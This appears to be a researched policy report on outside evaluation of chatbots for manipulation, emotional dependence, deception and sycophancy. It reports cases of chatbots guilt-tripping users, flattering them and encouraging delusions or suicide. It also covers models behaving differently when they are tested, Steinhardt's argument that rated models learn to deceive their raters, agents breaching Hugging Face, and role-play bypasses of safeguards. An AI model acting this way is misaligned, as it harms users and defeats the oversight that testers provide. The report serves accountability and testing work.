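# Independent evaluation of AI systems for manipulation, dependence and deception: proposals and what they require

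## What is being evaluated, and who counts as independent

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and the companion apps that run on similar models can change what people believe, mislead them, and become something they lean on for comfort. Independent evaluation for these effects means testing by people who do not answer to the company behind the system. Most testing is not independent in this sense. At a workshop in October 2024 Rumman Chowdhury, then chief executive of the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint about frontier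 companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models. Because these companies hold the data, logs and model access that testing requires, they largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, what the public sees and how to read the results. The paper also cites earlier research which found that existing tests concentrate on what text models can do and neglect the interaction between people and models, where manipulation and dependence arise.

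### Cognitive security

In this report, cognitive security means people's ability to keep control of their own beliefs and actions despite the influence of AI systems. According to *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework* (2026), most current work on cognitive security comes from military settings and concerns protecting human thinking from an adversary. That sense fits propaganda campaigns better than companion apps, which need not involve anyone who wishes users harm. The same paper defines cognitive security as the degree to which people rely on truthful information over other information when they judge and decide. This definition covers belief but not attachment. Someone can know what a chatbot is and still be unable to stop using it.

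The evaluations cover manipulation, dependence and deception. Persuasion is changing someone's beliefs or behaviour through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is unfair persuasion, which works by exploiting emotional or cognitive weaknesses or by deceiving. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to insure his new phone. The chatbot could persuade him to buy the policy by setting out the premium, the excess and the usual cost of a repair, or manipulate him into buying it by saying that only careless people go without cover.

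Emotional dependence is reliance on an AI system for comfort or company that the user finds hard to reduce or that displaces other relationships. Chatting with a companion app every evening isn't enough to make a student dependent, but she is if she tries to stop before her exams and can't, or if she no longer sees her friends. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists this risk under "emergent social phenomena", meaning harms that arise between people and AI systems and fit neither deliberate misuse nor malfunction. Ordinary safety testing can miss dependence because there may be no attacker to simulate and no faulty answer to catch.

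Deception occurs when a model causes someone to hold a false belief in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A shopping assistant deceives a customer if it tries to make a quick sale by saying that only two pairs of shoes are left when the warehouse is full. If it gives the wrong opening hours because its information is out of date, that is a mistake rather than deception. Sycophancy is a closely related tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. For example, a sycophantic model might praise a weak business plan because its owner plainly hopes for praise.

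The categories overlap. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Separating the two is still useful in practice because they require different evidence. A tester can recognise a guilt-inducing reply by reading it, but needs to know what was true and have some reason to think the falsehood served an end before calling a reply deceptive.

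### Why persuasion is not itself a harm

People often consult a chatbot wanting, or at least willing, to have their minds changed. A test that counted every changed mind as harm would penalize a system for talking users out of false beliefs. Evaluators therefore need to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influence, and most do so by looking at how the influence works. Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as offering facts, reasons and trustworthy evidence while leaving the listener room to deliberate, so that the attempt succeeds only if the case holds up under the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens that scrutiny. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts a model that supplies facts for a good healthcare decision with one that uses fear to push someone into a bad one.

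King's pair of cases varies both the method and the result. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) separates them. Process harm is injury to a person's autonomy or mental integrity from the way the influence operates. Outcome harm is any bad result that follows. Rational persuasion involves no process harm, though it can end badly. For example, a listener may lose money on an investment after hearing an honest, well-argued case for it. On this account, manipulation always involves process harm, even when it frightens a smoker into quitting.

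Not everyone accepts the last step. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that some apparent instances of manipulation are not clearly harmful, and that a broad definition can include something as innocent as a story that plays on the emotions. It also reports the counterargument that even well-meant manipulation overrides a person's own deliberation. Definitions also differ on awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding. A companion chatbot that openly pleads with a user to stay may hide nothing from her, so it arguably does not manipulate her under that definition, though it does under one based on exploiting weaknesses. The report acknowledges that harmful manipulation is difficult to separate from legitimate influence.

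The choice of definition has legal consequences. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. An evaluator who counts manipulative replies could therefore find many without showing a breach. Akbulut and colleagues still defend measuring the process. Before release, there are no users to observe, but testers can reliably capture the model's behaviour. Researchers also cannot ethically inflict significant harm on volunteers to find out whether a product causes it.

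### Capability, propensity and impact

Even with an agreed definition of manipulation, "does this chatbot manipulate people?" can mean several things. For example, when a user tells a companion chatbot that she is going to bed, it can wish her good night, or it can reply that it will be lonely and had thought she cared more than that.

Capability is what a model can do when asked. To measure it, a tester might instruct a chatbot to keep a user talking by making her feel guilty, then judge whether the replies would plausibly have that effect. A model that writes fluent dialogue will probably succeed unless its developer has trained it to refuse.

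Propensity is what the model tends to do without being asked. To measure it, the tester leaves the chatbot's ordinary instructions in place, runs perhaps 1,000 conversations in which the user says goodbye, and counts how many times the chatbot tries to make the user feel guilty for leaving. If it does so in 80 of them (the numbers are invented), the propensity is 8 per cent. That figure applies to one version of the model, one set of instructions and one sample of users, and may change if any of these do.

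Impact is what happens to the people who use the system. A user made to feel guilty by a reply may stay for another twenty minutes, or she may find it tiresome and delete the app. Counting replies won't show which, so the tester needs a comparison, for example by giving a randomly chosen group of users a version that only says good night. Time spent is the easiest outcome to compare, but sleep, mood and contact with friends would be more informative, since a longer conversation is not in itself harmful. Under one definition that *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* considers, an action harms a person if she would on balance have been better off without it. Comparing her with her own starting point is simpler, but it assumes that any large change is for the worse, so a user who became much less lonely would count as harmed.

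A chatbot can score high on one of these measures and low on another. It may be very capable of using guilt to manipulate users but never do so. That is reassuring, but a company that wants longer sessions could instruct it to start. A chatbot may also use guilt often without any effect, and users may grow dependent on one that is warm and always available but never sends a manipulative reply. Experiments by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind give some support to measuring these things separately, because the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds.

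Testers can study these quantities at lower cost with simulated users and automated judges. A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a person, which lets a tester run many long conversations without recruiting anyone. An automated judge is a language model that scores the transcripts for a defined behaviour, such as trying to make the user feel guilty for leaving. Both tools affect construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. For example, if the simulated user never feels guilty, the test can show propensity but not impact. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may also change how the model behaves and make its measured propensity misleadingly low.

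### Evaluations and audits

Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation from audit, though writers on the subject often use the terms interchangeably. An evaluation is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that operates it. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. Verification falls between the two and means confirming whether one specific claim is true.

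An evaluator measures how often the companion chatbot uses guilt, while an auditor starts from something the company has said or must do. If the company has promised that its product never discourages users from leaving, the auditor might repeat the measurement, but would also read the company's own test results, review user complaints, and ask who approved the release and on what evidence. An audit can therefore find conduct that chatting with the product would not reveal, but it needs a claim or standard worth checking. A company that has promised nothing about emotional dependence can pass an audit of its promises, and Brundage and colleagues concede that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI yet exist. They therefore want auditors to apply best practice as well as the company's own claims.

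### First, second and third parties

Evaluations are usually classified by the evaluator's distance from the company. In first-party evaluation, the company tests its own product. In third-party evaluation, the tester neither builds nor sells the system and does not answer to the company that does. Second-party evaluation covers everything in between, typically testing by someone with a contract or working relationship with the company. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) presents the three as a range from first-party evaluation, which has the deepest access, to third-party evaluation, which has the greatest independence, and argues that all three are needed.

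Papers disagree about how to classify evaluators that are neither in-house nor fully independent. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a second-party audit is one by a contractual counterparty, such as a public agency checking software it is buying. In *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), it can be one by another team in the same organisation, which most people would call in-house. A firm that a developer hires to test its model is even harder to classify. *Outsider Oversight* reports that some would call it a third party, while others would deny that it is external because the developer pays it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls a hired auditor "external" and reserves "third-party" for auditors the company has not hired. Longpre classes the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, as second-party, along with OpenAI's network of recruited testers. Under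 the definition based on hiring, an institute that the developer has not hired would seem to be a third party.

So a claim that a "third party" has tested a model conveys rather little until one knows the terms.

### What "independent" can mean

Five separate powers are at stake, and an evaluator can hold some of them without the others.

Kalkar and colleagues observe that outside evaluations typically happen because a company has opted in or commissioned them. Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, and they favour standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor.

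Payment is the most familiar worry about auditors' independence. A fee that does not vary with the verdict removes the most direct incentive for bias, but Brundage and colleagues consider it insufficient, because an auditor may still suspect that the next contract, or continued access, depends on a favorable finding.

Independence also depends on who sets the questions. A company that commissions a study of whether its chatbot claims to be human won't learn from it whether the chatbot makes users feel guilty. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over a test's framework (what counts as harm, which metrics and automated scorers to use) from authority over its content (the tasks, data and languages used within a framework someone else has set). Its main example is a 2025 international exercise, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom,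 in which Kenya's AI Safety Institute built tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. No document shows that Kenya ran a model. Kenyan staff were credited as co-authors of the report, but that does not establish that they could have repeated the test by themselves.

Control of access covers the model, the records of its use and the computers used to run tests. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control this infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. This result is suggestive, but it follows partly from their measure of independence, which includes whether an evaluator can keep testing without risking its access. They add that an evaluator must be able to repeat its tests and continue them through later releases of the model, which is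 easy to overlook in a one-off study. Otherwise, its independence lasts only as long as the current arrangement.

The last consideration is who controls publication. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access to internal systems and staff. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing the findings have already appeared. A company's control over publication can be partial. Brundage and colleagues would let a company publish a summary and keep the full report for its board, its executives and in some cases its regulators, provided the auditor attests that the summary is fair.

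A university researcher who tests a public chatbot on a research grant picks the questions and publishes freely, but sees only what any customer sees. An evaluator embedded in the company may see nearly everything, but is there at the company's invitation. Proposals for reform differ mainly in which of these powers they would take from the company and who would get them. One would support universities, non-profits and other public-interest groups to test from outside. Another would leave most testing with developers, who would invite outsiders in for a single study or as embedded evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sees such assessments as a way to confirm a company's claims and supplement its expertise "where appropriate". Supporters of licensing would give the task to independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies licensed to check whether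 an AI system meets stated requirements. Others would give it to public authorities, which can hold legal powers that no private evaluator has.

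## The case for public-interest testing from outside the companies

When a chatbot flatters someone into a bad decision, or keeps a lonely teenager talking past midnight, the harm falls on the user and her family, while the company may gain because longer conversations count as engagement. The user had no say in how the company tested its product and can read little of what it found. Supporters of public-interest testing conclude that testers should be accountable to people like her. A consumer magazine that reviews child car seats buys them in a shop, as a parent would, and publishes its findings without asking the manufacturer. A university or charity can test chatbots in much the same way, because they are also on open sale. If testers needed permission, a company could choose the ones it preferred.

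The case for outside testing is stronger for these harms than for some others. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon takes rare expertise and perhaps a version with its safeguards switched off, but manipulation and dependence arise in ordinary conversations, which anyone with an account can hold. Outside testers can also be more numerous and varied. Longpre estimated in April 2025 that about a billion people used general-purpose AI systems, in far more languages than a company's testing team is likely to speak, and noted that outside testers could include doctors, lawyers and journalists.

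### Steinhardt's argument

Jacob Steinhardt argued for work on these harms in *Cognitive Security as an AI Safety Cause Area*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 25 May 2026. He is an assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley. His profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him as the founder and chief executive of Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds tools for understanding frontier AI. Transluce develops evaluations, including some on mental health, so he has a professional stake in more independent evaluation, which is a reason to check his factual claims with some care.

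Steinhardt cites three kinds of harm that he believes have already begun. He writes that frontier models are now as persuasive as humans on political issues, and that further training makes them more so. Many people, some with no history of mental illness, have reportedly developed delusions after long chatbot conversations, and children have killed themselves after chatbots encouraged them towards suicide. The third harm is impersonation, as when scammers used live deepfaked video to pose as the finance chief and other staff of the engineering firm Arup, and an employee sent them $25.6 million in 15 transfers.

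These examples support different kinds of testing. The persuasion result concerns capability and, as the previous section explained, changing someone's mind is not in itself harmful. The Arup fraud did not involve a chatbot harming its own user, so a tester could not learn about it by talking to ChatGPT. The delusions and suicides are the strongest reason to test conversational products, although reports of them cannot establish how common they are or how often the chatbot was the cause.

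Steinhardt accepts that many of the people affected so far were already vulnerable, such as children, the elderly and people with existing mental health problems. He expects a wider range of people to be affected as models improve, in the worst case everyone, and points out that the Arup employee was a typical finance professional.

Part of Steinhardt's reasoning comes from his earlier essay, *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, which concerns models trained on ratings from human supervisors. It defines deception as fooling or manipulating the supervisor, instead of doing the task, because this earns an equal or better rating. Steinhardt expected several trends to make this more likely. With more training data, a model can learn more about what its raters miss. In longer dialogues, it can infer a particular person's politics, fears and wishes and adapt to them, whereas in a short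 exchange it can only use what works on the average person. A model that can act on the internet could also fabricate evidence for a false claim, for example by posting the claim on a forum under an invented name and then linking to the post.

Steinhardt also argued that blatant deception might appear abruptly. Suppose raters score answers from 1 to 7, giving a good honest answer 6, an undetected deceptive answer 6.5 and a detected one 1. If the model escapes detection with probability *p*, deceiving earns 6.5*p* + (1 − *p*) on average, which exceeds 6 only when *p* is above about 91 per cent. A rise in the model's success rate from 90 to 92 per cent would therefore change its highest-scoring strategy from never deceiving to always deceiving. Steinhardt adds that the real change would be smoother, because some questions make deception easier than others.

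The scores are invented, and the argument concerns paid raters, not members of the public. Applying it to users means also assuming that habits that fool raters will fool users. That seems plausible for flattery, since both groups enjoy it. If the argument is right, a clean test result for one model is little evidence about its successor, and testers would have to repeat their work with every release.

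Steinhardt also identifies parties with a reason to exploit these weaknesses: governments that want to control their citizens, developers that want more engagement, and advertisers that want sales. A company's own testers work for a developer, so their employer has one of these incentives.

He makes three policy requests. The first is for "meaningfully independent" evaluation of AI systems for risks to cognitive security. He doesn't say who would carry it out, so an evaluator invited by the company might satisfy him. The second is for transparency about training incentives and about how models behave in situations that matter for safety, particularly in long conversations. An outsider can observe that a chatbot flatters people, but can't tell from conversations alone whether its developer trained it with rewards for getting users to return. The third is for clearer liability law for harms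 that AI causes. This would strengthen the other two requests, since a company that may have to pay damages has a reason to read an outsider's findings before they reach a court.

On the technical side, Steinhardt wants simulations of how people respond to AI systems, so that tests can run at scale, and large studies with human volunteers to check the simulations and measure long-term effects. An unscrupulous company could also use realistic simulations to practise manipulation, but they would probably help outside testers more, because the company can already experiment on its customers and outsiders have none to observe.

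Ginis and Klein reached a similar conclusion in the Belgian newspaper *De Standaard* in 2026. They called for a coalition to protect cognitive security, like the one organisations had formed to protect software from AI-driven attacks.

### Child safety and the attorneys general

Steinhardt thinks independent evaluation has an unusually good chance politically because child safety already has a powerful coalition behind it in the United States. As evidence, he claims that child-safety advocates were the main group that blocked a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate struck the moratorium from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Child safety featured prominently in the opposition, but so did the states' right to make their own laws, which brought in Republican governors and attorneys general of both parties. Child-safety advocates were certainly an important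 part of the coalition, but such a lopsided vote doesn't show which objection was decisive, so it can't establish that they were the main group.

The alliance with parents' groups could also narrow the work. Those groups may prefer age limits to evaluations, and a test designed for teenagers can miss effects on older users, such as a 70-year-old widower.

Before Steinhardt's post, state attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law, had asked for something close to what he wants. In August 2025, 44 of them warned Apple, Meta, Google, OpenAI and other companies that they would be held accountable for harm to children, according to Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Joins Bipartisan Coalition* (2025). In December, a coalition of 42 wrote again about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. Pennsylvania's Dave Sunday led the coalition, according to Pennsylvania Attorney General's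 *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* dates the letter to 9 December and its publication to the next day. The attorneys general cited at least six deaths in which chatbots were allegedly implicated, including two teenage suicides and a murder-suicide, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

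Storyboard18, which counts 13 companies among the recipients, gives the fullest account of what the attorneys general wanted from outside testers:

- **Third-party audits.** Outside parties, for example academic or civil society groups, should audit large language models specifically for sycophantic and delusional outputs.
- **Testing before release.** Companies should run safety tests before they release a model, and should let the outside parties evaluate it at that stage too, without retaliation.
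- **Publication.** The outside parties should not need the company's approval to publish.

The attorneys general also wanted companies to handle mental health incidents much as they handle cybersecurity breaches. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) lists recall procedures, permanent on-screen warnings and named executives responsible for the problem among their other requests.

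The attorneys general asked companies to let outsiders test unreleased models and to give up control over what those testers reported. Their request on publication matches the public-interest position in full. Their request on access goes further than uninvited testing can, because outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless the company provides it.

The letter could not create a legal duty to admit auditors, although Storyboard18 describes the audits as mandatory. In it, the attorneys general respectfully urged the companies to act and gave them a deadline of 16 January 2026. Companies could refuse the audits, but the letter had force because the attorneys general can take them to court under existing law. As Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs* reports, they reminded the companies that in many states it is a crime to encourage someone to commit a crime, or to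 coerce someone into suicide.

### Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT

A test that Common Sense Media published in October 2026 shows what outsiders can do with only user accounts. Common Sense Media is an American non-profit that advises families on media and technology. Its Youth AI Safety Institute, which the OpenAI Foundation partly funds, examined how ChatGPT treats teenagers.

According to Business Today, testers opened new teen accounts, linked them to parent accounts, and held conversations of up to an hour about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating. The parent accounts received no alerts. Alerts came only when testers used much older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. A parent who turned on the feature after becoming worried about their child might therefore have received no warning about the child's next such conversation.

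The testers also judged whether ChatGPT recommended a hotline or professional help when Common Sense Media considered it necessary. Across the mental health conditions tested, ChatGPT failed to do so in more than one in four of these cases. The organisation had separately set a benchmark of 95 per cent for each of five severe harms it called "Red Lines", and ChatGPT fell short on three of them.

Age checks did no better. When testers on accounts registered to adults said they were 13, ChatGPT acknowledged their age but did not switch to the version for under-18s. It also talked like a friend, claiming to have feelings and moods. The study mode is meant to stop pupils from simply collecting answers, but testers could get round it by choosing an option labelled "Show me the answer". Common Sense Media called for better age estimation and parental alerts, among other changes, and for independent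 testing before companies again market such features to teenagers. Business Today's article includes no reply from OpenAI.

The reliability of the scores depends partly on how many conversations the testers held. With a hypothetical 20 conversations about a given harm, one extra failure would move the score by five points, enough to turn a pass into a fail. The scores also depend on the organisation's own judgement of when a referral was necessary. The findings on alerts and age checks need less interpretation, because a parent either receives an alert or does not, and anyone with two accounts can try to repeat the tests.

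The test could not show why the alerts failed to arrive. OpenAI might have set the system to wait for a pattern, to avoid alarming parents over one dark joke, or the system might have been faulty. The two explanations call for different remedies, and only someone with access to the design could tell which is right.

### Legal exposure and the proposed safe harbour

Outside testers may not need a company's invitation, but they still depend on its tolerance. In Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), Kevin Klyman, Shayne Longpre and colleagues explain that the terms of service of leading generative AI companies prohibit outside research on safety and trustworthiness. Researchers who go ahead risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. Companies have suspended the accounts of researchers who reported flaws, even though many of the most prominent companies had promised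 at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

People who look for conventional security holes in software are better protected. They have voluntary promises from companies, established norms for disclosure and safeguards from the US Department of Justice. They may also be paid. Longpre notes that Google alone gave $12 million in a year to researchers who found such flaws. People who find that a chatbot encourages delusions have had little of this support, and they tend to keep quiet, email one company or post the finding on social media. Emailing one company doesn't help the users of other models with the same fault, so Longpre proposes a standard report form and a system that sends each report to every developer concerned.

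A good measurement of manipulation or dependence may need thousands of automated conversations, or adults posing as 13-year-olds, and terms of service can forbid both. Much of the testing, though, is ordinary conversation, such as telling a chatbot that the user is going to bed, and a company would gain little by suing over that. Account suspension is a more practical danger than a lawsuit. Common Sense Media learned how parental alerts worked only because some of its accounts had lasted for weeks, and a company could have ended that part of the test by closing them early.

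The proposed remedy is a safe harbour, in which a company promises not to sue researchers (legal protection) or suspend their accounts (technical protection) for research done in good faith. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for one. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven major developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* records two partial exceptions. Cohere permitted deliberate stress testing if researchers disclosed what they found, but made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI, after seeing an early draft of the proposal, extended its existing safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though "academic" may not cover journalists or parents' groups.

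Nearly two years after the open letter, the attorneys general were still asking for evaluation without retaliation, which suggests that voluntary promises had not secured it.

A safe harbour would leave some problems unsolved. Somebody has to decide what counts as good faith, and if the company decides, outsiders would still effectively need its permission. It would also stop the company from punishing outsiders without obliging the company to show them anything.

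### Finished products and alarming cases

Critics can fairly object that outside evaluators test a product only once it is on sale, when some users may already have been harmed. They do not see how the product was trained or the records of how people use it, and the company may change it before they finish writing up their results.

Late testing still has value. In a proposal to Congress, the Federation of American Scientists argues that risk assessments before release are insufficient when tens of millions of Americans use generative AI, and that someone must also assess the risks as they develop. The Common Sense Media test supports this, because parental alerts, linked accounts and age checks belong to the product built around the model, and an evaluator given only the bare model before release could not have tested them. Dependence may take months to form, so some evidence of it cannot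 exist until people have used the product. The objection does show that outside testing cannot replace scrutiny of training and internal records.

A second objection is that campaigning organisations have an incentive to pick alarming cases. They want attention, and one transcript of a chatbot failing a suicidal teenager will attract more of it than 500 in which nothing goes wrong. Chat logs from people who believe a chatbot harmed them have a similar weakness. They can show in detail how a delusion grew over thousands of messages, but not how many users experience anything like it.

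Even a study with a fair sample needs a fair comparison. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin discusses a study that compared ordinary chatbots with anonymous strangers on Reddit and with an AI that researchers had instructed to condemn the user. He observes that a normal chatbot may well look sycophantic in that company, but might look quite different compared with a sympathetic spouse or a night spent brooding alone. His point matters most for claims about impact. It matters less when a chatbot fails to refer a teenager in crisis to help, because that breaks a standard of conduct whatever anyone else would have done, although the resulting harm still depends on where else the teenager might have turned.

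Outsiders can answer much of the complaint about selection by publishing their scenarios and pass marks before testing, reporting every conversation, and running the same test on rival products. Common Sense Media's fixed benchmark is a step toward this. Shared methods would help more, but *Position: AI Development Should Prioritize Cognitive Security* (2026) describes research on AI's cognitive effects as ad hoc and fragmented, with no common framework.

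Some of the people who might supply independent testing met at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill on 19 and 20 October 2026, at the first conference of the AI Psychological Research Coalition. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports that the philosopher-psychologist Zak Stein founded the coalition with the university's Winston Center on Technology and Brain Development, Tristan Harris's Center for Humane Technology, the Human Change Foundation and the campaign group Fairplay for Kids. The organisers expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the university who helped convene the conference, had surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one state. More than half were using chatbots, and between two and four in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child.

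The participants agreed on seven areas for urgent research, including mental illness, dependency, relationships and child development. They also planned shared research infrastructure and a literature review that they would keep up to date. The policy, legal and public health groups among them agreed to work with academic psychologists on frameworks for safety testing. The coalition calls its literature review "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy", and a speaker from the Future of Life Institute, one of the conference's partners, declared a public health emergency. Companies will probably cite such remarks against the coalition's members when they publish unwelcome results. That January, a World Health Organization workshop of more than 30 specialists had reached a related position in drier language. It concluded that governments and industry should treat the use of generative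 AI as a public mental health concern, including the use of products not designed for mental health.

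## The case for testing by developers, with outsiders invited

The developer of a chatbot can test it long before outside groups have access. It also has records of how people use its existing products, and it employs the staff who trained them. Most importantly, it can act on what it finds by retraining the model, rewriting its standing instructions or withdrawing it, while a university that finds a chatbot flattering its users can only publish its findings. Developers conclude that they should do most of the testing themselves and invite outsiders in where they would add something.

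Two Anthropic studies, described in *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils* on the French technology site Clubic, show what developers can learn from usage records. The first, published in April 2026, began with a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. After filtering, about 6 per cent of the remaining conversations concerned personal advice. Claude sometimes mistook friendliness for romantic interest, or blamed a user's partner after hearing only the user's side, and Anthropic says it changed the training to reduce this. The second study covered 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025 and found messages drafted by Claude that some users had apparently sent and then regretted. No outside group could have assembled either sample, but the researchers cautioned that conversations alone cannot confirm what happened to people afterwards.

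The Frontier Model Forum gives two further reasons for keeping outsiders in a supporting role. The first is that few outside organisations can yet do this work rigorously and securely, and their results are hard to compare without common technical standards. The second is that access carries security risks, so the Forum would give assessors only the information they need and protect training data and model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. The security argument is weaker for manipulation than for weapons, since assessors can do much of the work through ordinary conversation and a leaked transcript would do little damage.

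### What outsiders would be invited to do

The Forum describes three functions for third-party assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. Its examples come from biological weapons, hacking and autonomous AI research, but all three could apply to manipulation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. Suppose a developer reports that its companion chatbot tried to make users feel guilty in 1 per cent of test conversations. An assessor could rerun the test with the same prompts and scoring. She could review the method, for example by checking whether the automated judge recognises a line such as "Of course, go, I'm used to being alone." Or she could read the developer's written reasoning and ask whether the 1 per cent figure supports its conclusion that the product is safe for teenagers. The Forum concedes that a rerun may need a near-identical model and complete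 documentation, which developers often find difficult to supply. It also concedes that documents describe how safeguards should work rather than how they perform.

In a robustness assessment, the assessor uses her own methods. Instead of repeating the developer's tests of single goodbyes, she might play a lonely user who returns forty evenings in a row. She might also attack the safeguards, for example by asking the chatbot to play a jealous boyfriend in a story and checking whether the jealousy continues after the story ends. The Forum would let the developer's own staff do some of this work if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original tests, but their work would still be first-party testing.

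In supplementation, outsiders fill gaps in the developer's expertise or staffing. A child psychologist might write test dialogues in which a 14-year-old gradually stops mentioning her friends. The psychologist helps build the test but is not asked whether the model should be released.

An assessor who only reruns a developer's tests will miss any harm the developer has no test for. An assessor who reviews the developer's methods or uses her own might find it, but the developer decides whether to invite her, when, and how much she may examine. The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from a critical capability threshold. The extent of outside assessment for manipulation therefore depends a good deal on whether the developer has set such a threshold.

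### How company frameworks treat manipulation

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model acquires one. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The April 2026 version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets one "critical capability level" for it. A model reaches this level if, over the course of its interactions with people, it can systematically and substantially change their beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts, and one could reasonably expect this to result in additional harm on a severe scale. The baseline is a world without generative AI. Google calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

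Before a new frontier model's first external release, Google tests how close it is to the critical level. It sets a lower alert threshold so that a model should not reach the critical level unnoticed between assessments. If a model passes the alert threshold, Google analyses the risk, with outside experts "as needed", and draws up a response plan. The plan will usually consist of safeguards, but Google may instead move the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. A model that reaches the critical level needs a safety case, a documented argument that its risks are acceptable, and an internal governance body must approve the safety case before external release. When weighing the risk, Google may count in the model's favour that a rival already offers an equally capable one with weaker safeguards.

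Google has done some work to support the level. Its tests for Gemini 3 Pro build on experiments with human participants, and King notes that the company has released the materials anyone would need to run such studies. Outsiders can therefore confirm its findings in some form without an invitation, at least on models already on sale.

However, the level covers only misuse by people who intend harm, so it leaves out most emotional dependence. The April 2026 version also introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set them for weapons and misalignment, but not for manipulation. It says its other responsibility practices deal with risks outside the framework.

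By contrast, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) removed persuasion from the capabilities the company tracks. To qualify, a risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not go through them one by one. It also said that many of the problems persuasion raises need solutions at the level of systems or society.

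In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz could find only one technical ground for excluding persuasion, the requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable. He accepted leaving out harms that society can repair as they appear, but objected that persuasion might be impossible to stop or undo once it began. For example, people who have come to trust a chatbot over their families may not want that trust undone.

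OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead handle persuasion through limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would therefore stop assessing models for this risk before release.

In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). When OpenAI assessed its new model Astra in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 announcement for the framework it was applying.

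By then OpenAI had brought manipulation back in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI sets three tiers of capability for hacking, weapons and loss of control over a model, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may suit the problem better than testing beforehand.

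This argument has some merit for influence operations, OpenAI's main example. A political post looks much the same whether a voter or a propaganda office asked for it, and only patterns across many accounts reveal the office. The argument is weaker when the user is the one being manipulated, because a tester can often see the manipulation in one conversation before release.

OpenAI's Model Spec covers more of what happens to the user. The company reorganised it in October 2026 around five values, among them honesty, care and helping people make their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI admitted that its models do not yet fully reflect the new text. The spec gives outside assessors a standard to test against, but OpenAI has not promised to withhold a model that fails to meet it.

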